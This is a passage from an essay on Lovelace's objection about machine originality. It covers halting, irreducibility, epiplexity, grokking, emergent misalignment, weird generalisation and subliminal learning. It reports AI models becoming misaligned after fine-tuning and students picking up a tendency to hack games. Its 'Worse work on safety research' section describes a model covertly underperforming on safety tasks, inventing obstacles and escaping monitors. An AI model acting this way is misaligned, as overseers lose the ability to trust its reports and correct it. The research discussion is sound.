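Some people give a different reason why programs are unpredictable. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to predict whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. If H predicts that D will stop when given its own text, D runs forever. If H predicts that D will run forever, D stops. Either way H is wrong, so no such H exists.

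Turing's 1950 paper contains a closely related result. For any question-answering machine, someone can describe a second machine, suitably related to the first, and ask whether the second will ever answer "Yes" to anything. The first machine will either answer wrongly or never answer. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the limit to every property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack, such as whether the program ever outputs a number above 100.

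These theorems rule out a checker that could read any program and determine with certainty whether it will ever do a given thing. They do not show that any particular program is unpredictable. A program that counts to ten and stops is easy to predict, and designers can limit themselves to programs whose behaviour they can prove. The proof also requires D to contain a copy of the method meant to predict it, and few programs contain a copy of their designer's reasoning.

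The theorems also assume unlimited storage, but the Manchester machine had only about 2¹⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible states. If it were left alone for more steps than that, it would have to return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. An observer who waited long enough could therefore always find out whether it stops.

A language model is finite in the same way. It produces each token with a fixed amount of arithmetic, and it always stops if its output length is limited. Suppose a designer wants to know whether any 1,000-token prompt would make the model write a certain sentence under greedy decoding. The question is decidable, because the designer could in principle try every prompt, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts, far too many to try in practice.

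### Rules without shortcuts

The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who studied Rule 30 in the 1980s, proposed an idea closer to Turing's experience. He called a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with much less work than running it step by step.

Rule 15 has a shortcut. Its formula is "new cell = NOT left", so at every step each value moves one place to the right and flips. After 48 steps each value has flipped an even number of times, so the result is the starting row moved 48 places to the right, except at the ends of the row. A million steps are no harder to predict. If Rule 30 is irreducible, its centre column has no such shortcut, and anyone who wants the value after a million steps has to do something like the whole calculation.

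Wolfram suspected that irreducibility is common among systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple. Proving it for a particular rule requires ruling out every possible shortcut, including those nobody has thought of. Shortcuts can go unnoticed for decades. Since the 1960s, the standard method for the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing, had taken about N log N steps for N numbers, but Aaronson describes how OpenAI found methods that take fewer. People and machines can sometimes prove that no better shortcut exists. In the same week in November 2026, OpenAI proved that multiplying two n-by-n matrices can be done in about n²·²⁵ operations and that no method can do essentially better.

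Irreducibility would not make a program unpredictable to everyone, because its designer could run it in private and learn the answer first. It implies only that nobody can get the answer much sooner than the program does. It also concerns exact outcomes, so some features of a program's behaviour may still be easy to predict. For example, anyone can predict the left edge of Rule 30 after a million steps, even if there is no shortcut for predicting the centre.

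### Randomness and structure for a limited observer

The centre column of Rule 30 and the strategies of AlphaZero both come from fixed rules whose results a designer could not work out by hand. A player could learn something from AlphaZero's games but, as far as anyone can see, nothing from the column. Finzi and colleagues separate these cases by splitting what a limited observer finds in data into two amounts.

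Suppose that the observer can run programs for at most T(n) steps on data of n bits. The observer looks for a program P that assigns a probability to each possible value of the data X. A program costs its own length, |P|, plus the average surprisal that it leaves:

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

Let P* be the program with the lowest total cost among those that run within the time limit. Then

epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

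time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log 1/P*(X)]

Epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, is the length of the best description of the regularities the observer can use. Time-bounded entropy is the surprise that remains after the observer has used those regularities.

A source might toss a coin 500 times and write each result twice, giving 1,000 bits. If a program that treats every bit as a separate coin toss is 20 bits long, it leaves 1,000 bits of surprise, for a total of 1,020. A program that uses the repetition might be 60 bits long and leave 500, for a total of 560. If no other program has a smaller total than this, the epiplexity is 60 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 500. For 1,000 separate coin tosses, the epiplexity would be tiny and the entropy about 1,000. For 1,000 alternating 0s and 1s, both would be tiny.

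Both amounts depend on T. An observer with more time can run more programs, so their total cannot rise, but the division between structure and surprise may change.

With these definitions, a deterministic program can create information. Let U_k be a random seed of k bits and G a good pseudorandom generator that stretches it to n bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to polynomial time,

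H(G(U_k)) − H(U_k) > n − k − nε(k) − c

where ε(k) is the largest advantage that any feasible test can gain over the generator, and c is a constant. If a generator turns 256 bits into a million, it raises the entropy by 999,744 bits, less a small correction. For the observer with unlimited computation whom the earlier inequalities assume, the output still has at most 256 bits of entropy, because that observer can try every seed.

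A companion to the theorem shows that the epiplexity of the generator's output is at most c + nε(k), which is close to a constant. The output therefore contains almost a million bits of surprise but practically nothing to learn.

### Rules 15, 30 and 54

Finzi and colleagues looked for the same difference in cellular automata. They took random rows of 64 cells, applied one rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Each rule's dataset had 100 million tokens. Besides Rules 15 and 30, they used Rule 54, in which a cell's new value is centre XOR (left OR right).

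They estimated epiplexity from the training process. One of their methods adds up how far the model's error at each training step exceeds its final error. If the error never falls, the model has learned nothing and the sum is near zero. If the error falls almost at once, there was little to learn and the sum is small. If it falls steadily over a long period, the sum is large.

| Rule | New cell | Error during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
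|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | NOT left | Falls quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | left XOR (centre OR right) | Does not improve | High | Low |
| 54 | centre XOR (left OR right) | Keeps falling with more computation | Medium | High |

The three formulas are about equally short and take a computer about the same work to apply. The results differ because of what the rules do over many steps. Rule 15 moves the row along, which a model soon learns to copy. Rule 30 mixes the starting values so thoroughly that the models learned nothing useful. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel and collide, and models that learned more about these patterns predicted better.

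Despite these measurements, a laptop can compute Rule 30's final row in an instant, because applying a rule 48 times to 64 cells takes only 3,072 cell updates. The program is also very short, so an observer allowed to run it would find hardly any entropy in that row. The definitions cover every program that runs within the time limit, but nobody can search them all, so Finzi and colleagues searched among neural networks trained in a certain way. The high entropy they measured for Rule 30 therefore depends on that choice. Their two methods of estimating epiplexity can also give amounts that differ severalfold, but they mostly rank datasets in the same order, so the ranking of the three rules is more reliable than the exact amounts.

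A further experiment with Rule 54 shows how much the observer matters. Finzi and colleagues compared a model that had to predict the final row directly with one that could write out intermediate rows first. With little computation, the direct model did better, and its epiplexity rose as computation increased, probably because it had to learn a growing collection of patterns and what happens when they meet. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the model that wrote out the steps suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped sharply, most likely because this model had learned the short rule and could apply it repeatedly.

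So a limited observer may need to know more than a powerful one. The standard illustration is Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a grid. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The rule does not include the concept of a glider, a five-cell pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. An observer who can apply the rule thousands of times does not need this concept, but one who cannot will predict better by recognising gliders and knowing their speed and what they do when they collide. Finzi and colleagues suggest that this is what people mean by emergence and offer a formal definition, although they have not proved that the Game of Life satisfies it.

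This is a stronger version of Turing's argument than his own. His surprises came from calculations he had not done, and doing them might have taught him only that he had been careless. The designer of the Game of Life could be surprised by a glider, even though the rule fixes every glider in advance, and learn something that helps to predict other grids.

Most unpredictability is random detail, even in data that people care about. Finzi and colleagues compared web text, chess games and a large set of small images, using a fixed budget of computation. The images contained the most information in total but the least epiplexity, since over 99 percent of their information was random detail such as exact pixel values. Text had the most epiplexity, but even there it was a tiny fraction of the total information.

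A generator is the extreme case. Its designer cannot guess the next digit, but the designer asked for unpredictable digits and got them. If unpredictability were enough for surprise, a machine that surprised its designer would be easy to build and hardly worth arguing about. High epiplexity is a better sign, but epiplexity measures how much structure an observer can learn, regardless of what that structure is about. Finzi and colleagues warn that a model can learn a great deal of structure that is useless for the task at hand. Someone who sides with Lovelace can accept everything Turing said about unfinished sums and still ask whether the machine has come up with anything that matters.

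## The view that training puts things into a model that nobody chose

Near the end of his 1950 paper, Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but might still predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every step. Turing thought Lovelace's view seemed strange when applied to a machine that learns. He also wanted his definition of a machine to include those that work but whose engineers cannot satisfactorily describe how, because they built them largely by experiment.

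Turing expected readers to find a learning machine paradoxical, since its rules are supposed to be fixed. He answered that fixed rules govern the learning, while the rules that change are valid only temporarily. In a modern system, a fixed training algorithm changes the parameters.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it. His example was a machine at IBM that learned to play checkers. It scored each position with a weighted sum of factors such as pieces gained and mobility. From time to time it stopped playing and worked out which weights would best have separated the wins from the losses in past games. After ten to twenty hours it could beat its programmer. The programmer had supplied the factors but not the final weights, and Wiener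 saw originality in both the weights and the machine's tactics.

Wiener conceded that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually, but he worried about the delay. A machine works faster than its makers can follow, so they may work out what it was doing only after it has finished.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in the same journal that year. He held that, malfunctions aside, nothing comes out of a machine that has not gone in. Any intentions a machine seemed to have were the programmer's own, or followed from those by rules the programmer had laid down.

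Neither Samuel nor Turing thought the program had broken its rules, so they differed mainly over what "put in" covers. Samuel counted everything that follows from a program as something the programmer put in. Turing had already called it a mistake to assume that a person who has a fact in mind also has all its consequences in mind.

Samuel's position survives as the view that whatever a trained model does was already in its training data and looks new only to people who don't know the data well. In one sense this is true but nearly trivial, because the data, the algorithm and the seed together determine the model's parameters (apart from rounding). A pseudorandom generator's output is also fully determined, even when nobody can predict it. A stronger claim, and one worth testing, is that someone who examined the data carefully could have found the model's behavior there.

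A famous Go move fails that test. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game looked like a mistake to professional commentators, but AlphaGo won. Part of the program had learned from human games to predict what a person would play, and it put the probability of this move at about 1 in 10,000, a surprisal of 13.3 bits. The human games gave almost no reason to expect it. AlphaGo chose the move because its search rated the resulting position highly. The search was guided by what the program had learned from playing against itself, in games that nobody had picked either.

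### Addition on a circle

People can see a move on a board, but the method that produced it is spread over millions of parameters. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, calls this "creation without understanding". Engineers build such networks on purpose and know exactly what arithmetic each unit does, but they cannot work out from this what the whole network will be able to do. The training algorithm does not help them, because it reduces the network's error without specifying which method the network should use.

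Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, recovered such a method in full from a network small enough to analyze. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 and 50 make 37. The training data covered 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 51 comes after 50.

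The model soon got every training pair right, as if it had memorised them. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs stayed low for thousands of passes through the data, then rose to nearly 100 percent after about 10,000 passes. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

The network had learned to add by turning a circle. It assigns each number a an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. It then combines the two numbers with identities from school trigonometry:

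cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)). If a is 100 and b is 50, the answer 37 makes a + b − c equal 113. The angle w × 113 is a whole number of turns, so the cosine is 1, its highest value.

One value of k is not enough to single out 37, because with k = 14 the wrong answer 45 lands only about three degrees from it on the circle and has a cosine of 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five values, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the cosines for 37 add up to 5, while those for 45 partly cancel and add up to about 1.4.

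The researchers confirmed the account by removing frequencies from the network. It did no better than guessing without the five frequencies, but slightly better than before when they removed the other 95 percent. A formula using only the five frequencies also explained 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores.

The data fix the right answers but not the way of reaching them, and this is a difficulty for anyone with Samuel's view who says that the method was in the data. A memorised list fits the training pairs perfectly, and the network relied on one for thousands of passes. It switched to a general method because of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that the researchers had chosen to include. Without a constraint of this kind, the delayed generalisation did not occur. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that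 other training settings lead to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums. It also mentions a proof that the circle method maximises the margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong one.

The method therefore follows from the designers' choices, as Samuel would have insisted, but from their choices about training and not from anything they knew about circles. Someone could have derived it beforehand, but in practice people found it by dissecting the finished network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same method in an image generator trained to do the sums with pictures of numbers.

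Very little of this depended on chance. Each update used all the training pairs at once, so there were no shuffled batches, and grokking occurred with all five seeds the researchers tried. The jump looked sudden partly because they were tracking accuracy. The circle method grew steadily while accuracy on unseen pairs was still low, and accuracy jumped only later, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Someone who knew which frequencies to track would not have been surprised by the jump at pass 10,000.

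### A strategy that the data's author never used

In the addition task, the network and the process that produced its data both did addition. Finzi and colleagues built a case in which a model has to learn to do something that the process behind its data never does.

Their program generates a random table that gives, for each of eight symbols, the probabilities of which symbol comes next. It uses the table to write a sequence of 512 symbols, then blanks out the table's entries for some of the symbols. A language model receives the incomplete table and the sequence, and is trained on many such examples to predict each symbol from what came before.

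After a symbol whose entries are visible, the model can look up the probabilities. After a symbol whose entries are missing, it has to estimate them from the sequence so far. If C has appeared 20 times and D has followed it 15 times, D probably has about a three-in-four chance of coming next. The program that wrote the sequence never does this counting, because it had the complete table.

When only some of the table's entries were missing, the model's final error matched the lowest error achievable by using both strategies. It learned to look things up first and to count later. The data also had more epiplexity (learnable structure) in these cases than when the table was complete or entirely blank, which fits the idea that the model had to learn two methods.

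Finzi and colleagues tried a harder version with Rule 30. The program applied the rule four times to a row of 32 cells and hid a few of the starting values. The computation the model needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden values. This is what one would expect if the model was trying every combination and discarding those that did not fit, whereas the program had only applied the rule forwards.

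They compare the situation to a murder mystery, an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. The author can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues. A reader who wants to predict the name before the detective announces it has to work out the culprit from the clues, which the author never had to do. A model trained on human writing may likewise need skills that the people who wrote the text did not use.

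The program's code contains no counting, so the strategy was not in the process that made the data. Counting does help predict the sequences, though, and probability theory determines the best possible prediction from a given table and sequence. The result also surprised no one, because Finzi and colleagues had designed the task so that a good predictor would need both strategies. Their experiment shows that a model can contain a method that was absent from the process that made its data. Several experiments since 2025 bear directly on the separate question of whether a model can contain a method that its designers did not foresee.

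### Insecure code and praise for dictators

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which means they trained the finished model further on a small dataset. The dataset contained 6,000 ordinary programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. When the researchers then asked the model about other things, it sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or said that AI should enslave humans.

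They called the effect emergent misalignment, and *Nature* later published the work. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rates as 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 percent of answers to 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and training on nearly identical insecure code mostly did not when the requests said it was for a security course. The code alone therefore cannot account for the change, and what it implied about whoever would supply it also mattered.

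Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising. These ratings are better evidence than surprise expressed afterwards, because the researchers did not know which results had occurred.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found that it also occurs without training on code. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers. The model became misaligned in every case, but not when it was trained on correct answers. After training on bad advice about cars, it answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery.

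Other laboratories have found the same thing in models whose parameters are public. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four such models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, using the same random seed throughout. Between 17 and 35 percent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When the models were trained on good advice from the same fields instead, no more than 0.5 percent were.

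The exact rates are less reliable than the effect itself. Another language model usually grades the answers, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the rates shift substantially when a different judge grades the same text. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is brittle. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model at once, but the researchers found that the apparent cure was largely due to differences in response length. Even the security-course control does not always remove the effect. In a 14-billion-parameter model, Nadaf found misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2 percent of cases after training on insecure code, and in 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the version labelled as educational.

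The view that such effects are already in the data explains this case well if "the data" includes the original training text as well as the 6,000 examples. The original text contains many villains, and fine-tuning may make a model more likely to write as a kind of character it has already learned, more than it teaches the model to be malicious.

Reinforcement learning supplies some of the best evidence for this. Wang and colleagues rewarded another OpenAI model, o3-mini, for wrong answers in a narrow field, and it too became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than a written answer. That is far too little to describe a malicious character from scratch, but it might be enough to select an existing one. The small amount of training needed to reverse the effect also supports this, since about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment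 that insecure code had caused in GPT-4o.

Nadaf looked for such a character in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave the model the same text twice, once after telling it that the speaker was reckless and once after telling it that the speaker was cautious, and recorded how its internal numbers differed. The pattern of differences was similar in four unrelated fields. When he blocked this pattern during fine-tuning on bad advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. When he added it to a model without that fine-tuning, up to 45.4 percent of the answers were misaligned. But blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so he did not manage to separate the narrow lesson from the broader misalignment.

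*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow training wears away the good behaviour that developers had instilled earlier. But when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, which suggests that this is not the full explanation. It may still be part of the explanation, because OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some internal features become less active during the harmful training, and that reactivating some of them restores good behaviour.

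Vetter and colleagues tested the data explanation most directly. They identified internal features that could make a model misaligned, then searched a million web documents for the text that activated those features most strongly. They found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. If the web text were sufficient, fine-tuning on those documents should have produced misalignment, but it did not do so reliably. Fine-tuning did produce misalignment when a language model first turned the same material into questions and answers.

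So the training data contained both insecure code and material about dictators, but the connection between them was hard to see there. The 6,000 programming examples said nothing about dictators, and the web, which has plenty about them, gave little reason to expect that training on insecure code would make a model bring them up. One explanation, which *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises, is that a general change of character is more stable than a habit confined to code and fits the training examples with lower error. Nobody could have learned this by reading either set of documents, because it depends on how the model represents things and how training changes it.

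### Bird names and city names

In December 2025 Betley and colleagues published further experiments on what they called weird generalisation. In one, they fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved in other conversations as if it were in the nineteenth century, and named the electric telegraph as a major recent invention.

In another experiment, the training data paired requests for a place related to a number with old German place names, such as Danzig for the Polish city of Gdańsk. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) repeated this with Qwen3-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The data contained no nationalist text, but the model began to express German nationalism and mention the imperial and Nazi eras unprompted.

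These results are easier to explain from the training data than emergent misalignment is. Most people who write "Danzig" without comment are either writing about the past or have a view about whose city it is. A list of such names is evidence about the writer, and using that evidence helps a system predict text. Someone who read the list carefully might have guessed the outcome.

The result of the same team's experiment with the *Terminator* films is harder to predict from the training examples. They fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the robot that protects people in the second film. When they told the trained model that the year was 1984, in which the first film is set, it adopted the goals of the robot that kills people. The fine-tuning data contained only good goals, so a designer who checked every example would have found nothing wrong. The bad goals came from what the model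 had already learned about the films.

These cases do not seem to have been predictable, even though they all look reasonable once someone has explained them. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) observes that researchers have repeatedly been surprised by how models generalise, and that their predictions still rest on rules of thumb from earlier experiments. Researchers may yet find better rules. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports a regular relationship between how often a model shows a trained character in the field it was trained on and how often it shows that character elsewhere.

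### A preference passed on in numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. Unlike with the bird names, a reader can't see what the data have to do with the result.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which uses two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. The researchers instruct the teacher to love, for example, cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They throw out any reply that contains anything besides numbers and separators. They then fine-tune the student on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the cat.

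The effect does not appear with every animal, and it depends heavily on the conditions. In the strongest result from one set of trials, Nief and colleagues raised the share of a student model's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9 to 50.4 percent. When they tested the same student without the system prompt used in its training ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud..."), the share was only 12.9 percent.

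A reader could not find any trace of a wolf in the lists of numbers, but the signal must be there, since the student receives nothing else from the teacher. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found part of the signal in how often a teacher used each number. They made new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. In three versions of Pythia-160M, a small research model, these lists passed on between 40 and 92 percent of the original effect. In OLMo, a different family of models, they passed on only 5 to 36 percent, so the order or context of the numbers must matter more there.

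It remains to explain why the frequencies of some numbers should make a model like wolves. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument that depends on the student and the teacher starting from the same parameters. In outline, let the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small amount Δ. For any prompt, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how sensitive each output is to each parameter. If training reduces the squared difference between the two sets of outputs, the student's first step is in the direction JᵀJΔ. To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

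Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so a small enough step never moves the student away from the teacher and normally moves it closer. The calculation doesn't depend on what the prompts are about. Training the student to copy the teacher's numbers pulls its parameters towards the teacher's, which encode the teacher's preference for wolves. A student that starts from different parameters has a different J, so the product could have either sign.

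The argument is idealised, because a real student learns from sampled numbers and takes many steps. Tang and colleagues tested how much the shared start matters in practice. They compared Pythia students with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model, and counted how often a student was more likely to name the animal than every control was.

| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
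|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared starting point clearly helps transfer, but transfer also occurs without one far more often than chance would explain. Tang and colleagues found weak transfer even between Pythia and OLMo.

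Researchers disagree about how subliminal learning works inside large models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the instruction to love an animal acts like a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal state, and that the student learns to add nearly the same numbers. This let them predict which animal preferences the student would pick up. In a Qwen model, adding the numbers directly had no effect for four of the 16 animals they tried, and the student failed to pick up those four preferences. Nief and colleagues regard the effect as a by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged, because the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all the parameters, though in a much smaller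 model.

The effect isn't confined to favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students became better at counting letters after training on a teacher's unrelated output. Others, trained only on numbers, picked up a hidden tendency to cheat and tried to hack the game they were playing in 58.3 percent of episodes. According to *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a preference can even pass through the scores one model gives to another's work, although this happened only for some combinations of models and preferences.

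Whether the preference is in the data depends on who or what is reading it. The numbers carry a good deal of information about wolves for a student model that shares the teacher's starting parameters, very little for a different model, and none for a person. A designer who checks the training data by reading it, or by having an unrelated model read it, could therefore approve every line and still be surprised by the student's preference.

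### Worse work on safety research

In all of these experiments, researchers deliberately did something odd to a model. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a case that nobody set out to produce. Staff had seen its GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16 percent of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as research on making models more capable, and about 10 percent when OpenAI framed it as safety research. The model did not report that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

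The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown practically no gap, but in GPT-6 Astra the gap grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI associated it with the model's ethical doubts but did not find the exact cause. The company thought that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors.

The model may have picked up the habit from human writing, which includes stories of people who do a job badly on purpose because they think it is wrong. But GPT-5.6 Sol presumably learned from much the same kind of writing, so this guess does not explain why only the later model showed the gap. Samuel could still have maintained that nothing came out that had not gone in, but OpenAI could not say exactly what had caused the gap, even though it had the training data, the algorithm and every parameter of the finished model.

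## The view that surprise is not the same as originality

OpenAI did not foresee that GPT-6 Astra would do worse work on safety research, and could not fully explain the drop afterwards. Few people would call the bad work an achievement. Someone who sides with Lovelace could argue from this case that a machine may surprise its designers every day, whether through chance, long calculation or training, without originating anything.

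Lovelace never mentioned surprise. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Turing quoted her and then took up what he called a better variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He noted in a footnote to his 1950 paper that her sentence about what the engine can be ordered to do does not contain the word "only". Without that word, the sentence sets no limit on the engine. The limit comes from her sentence about originating, and it isn't obvious that a surprising output has any bearing on it.

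In a BBC talk in 1951, Turing said that if a program led a machine to do "something interesting which we had not anticipated", he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated something. He said much more about anticipation than about what makes a result interesting.

### Rainbows, toddlers and move 37

Sylvie Delacroix, who works on law and the ethics of AI, argued in 2021 that originality and surprise overlap only occasionally. A rainbow can surprise people without originating anything. A mother cannot predict what her toddler will do next, but she does not think everything the toddler does is original. A friend can also produce an original theorem without surprising anyone who knows the friend's ability.

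Delacroix calls a surprise trivial if it comes only from our limited ability to store and process data. Turing's surprise at voltages he had guessed wrongly is trivial in this sense, and so is surprise at the next digit from a pseudorandom generator. Other surprises make people question how they understand themselves or the world. A program that predicts crystal structures from the equations of quantum mechanics will mostly fill gaps in what scientists know, but one of its structures might lead them to rethink a hypothesis. Delacroix accepts that the boundary between the two kinds of surprise is blurred.

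She also asks whether the surprise came from an effort to originate something. AlphaGo's move 37 surprised experts enough to make them reconsider their ideas about Go. But she credits the experts with originating the new understanding, because they saw which assumptions the move called into question when they could have dismissed it as one more odd legal move. In her view, originating something means interpreting what other people expect well enough to challenge it and still make sense to them. She thought no existing system could do that.

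Turing remarked that finding something surprising takes a creative act by the observer, whatever the source, which partly answers this view. If Lee Sedol had played move 37, the commentators would have had to rethink just as much, and nobody would have credited them with his move. Their rethinking therefore cannot distinguish AlphaGo from a human player. Only the effort behind the move could do that, and effort is much harder to check. AlphaGo was also not quite like a rainbow, because it chose the move over others that its search rated lower.

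### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, tried to turn Lovelace's demand into something people could check. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord set out the conditions again in a paper on computer games, *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment*. A program A, designed by a person H, passes if and only if:

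1. A produces an output o.
2. A produced o through processes that it can repeat, and not through a fluke hardware error.
3. Neither H nor anyone equally well informed and equipped can account for o by pointing to A's design, its stored knowledge and its main functions.

The output can be a story, a proof or anything else. The designer may freeze the program, inspect its parts and take a year or two to explain the output.

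Originality is a much harder standard to meet than surprise. In *Machines with Minds?*, the engineer Robert Marks says that programs' answers sometimes surprise him but always result from the programming.

The repeatability requirement rules out outputs caused by hardware faults. If a stray particle flips a bit in a payroll program and the program prints a line of good verse, it fails the requirement because it can't do so again. Lucky outputs are also ruled out, because Bringsjord takes repeatability to mean that the program can produce other outputs just as impressive. A program that prints random letters might one day print a sonnet, but the next page would be gibberish.

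Ashby's chess player uses chance more skilfully and would go on playing well, so it meets this requirement. But the Geiger counter does not make its moves impossible to explain. Nobody can predict the clicks, but a designer who records them can show afterwards how they led to each move. Lucas allowed his machines only two options, acting at random or following rules, and neither helps a machine pass this test.

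Bringsjord describes two programs that fail to be original. One is BRUTUS, a storytelling program he built with David Ferrucci, which wrote "Hart's eyes were like big bleeding suns." The image is odd because Ferrucci had written a grammar for bizarre comparisons and given the program modifiers such as "bleeding" to use in them. The other is a theorem prover that settles a problem mathematicians have been stuck on for decades. The press would call it brilliant, but its designer could explain the proof completely from the axioms, the search method and the rules of inference.

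### Whether a trained network passes

The designers of a trained network can explain how they trained it but often not why it produced a particular output. Whether the network passes the original Lovelace Test, which requires an output its designers cannot explain, depends on what counts as an explanation. If a complete record of the arithmetic is enough, no network can pass, because its designers can always produce that record. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports a similar criticism, that the test is unbeatable because anyone able to build the program could explain the output given enough time, and for a learning system could work out what data it would have needed.

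If the explanation instead has to tell a person, in terms they can follow, why the network gave this output and not another, the test is too easy to pass. A network that mistakes a bus for an ostrich might pass, and so might GPT-6 Astra with its poor safety research. The result would also depend on how hard people had tried to explain the network. The small network that adds by rotating around a circle fails because Nanda and colleagues worked out how it does this. If they had given up, it would have passed with the same parameters.

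In an interview with Marks, Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), Bringsjord expected defenders of neural networks to say that black boxes meet his condition about explanation. He agreed that the networks are black boxes but denied that they originate anything, because the tasks they learn are mathematically simple. Perfect play in Go, for example, is well defined, and an ordinary search would find it with enough time and energy. He wanted a task for which nobody has such an algorithm, and said that a novel of the right sort would impress him, once he had checked that nobody had stored passages of it in advance.

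This amounts to a fourth condition, under which no mathematician has ever originated a proof. If the existence of a search method means that AlphaGo did not originate move 37, the same reasoning applies to proofs, because an ordinary search can find any proof that exists by listing every string of symbols in order of length and checking each one. A novel could still count as original, but only because nobody can write a program that checks whether a novel is good.

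Riedl replaced the test with one in which a judge chooses a type of work and sets constraints, such as a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with help from a talking cat. A referee vetoes constraints that would be unrealistic for an average person to meet. The judge keeps adding constraints until the program fails, and its score depends on the average number of rounds it passes across many judges. In 2014 no story generator could pass, while today's language models can write the talking-cat story in seconds. But neither literary quality nor the designer's ability to explain the result affects the score. Writing a story to a judge's specification is also close to following orders, which Lovelace said the engine could do.

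### Creative surprise and noise

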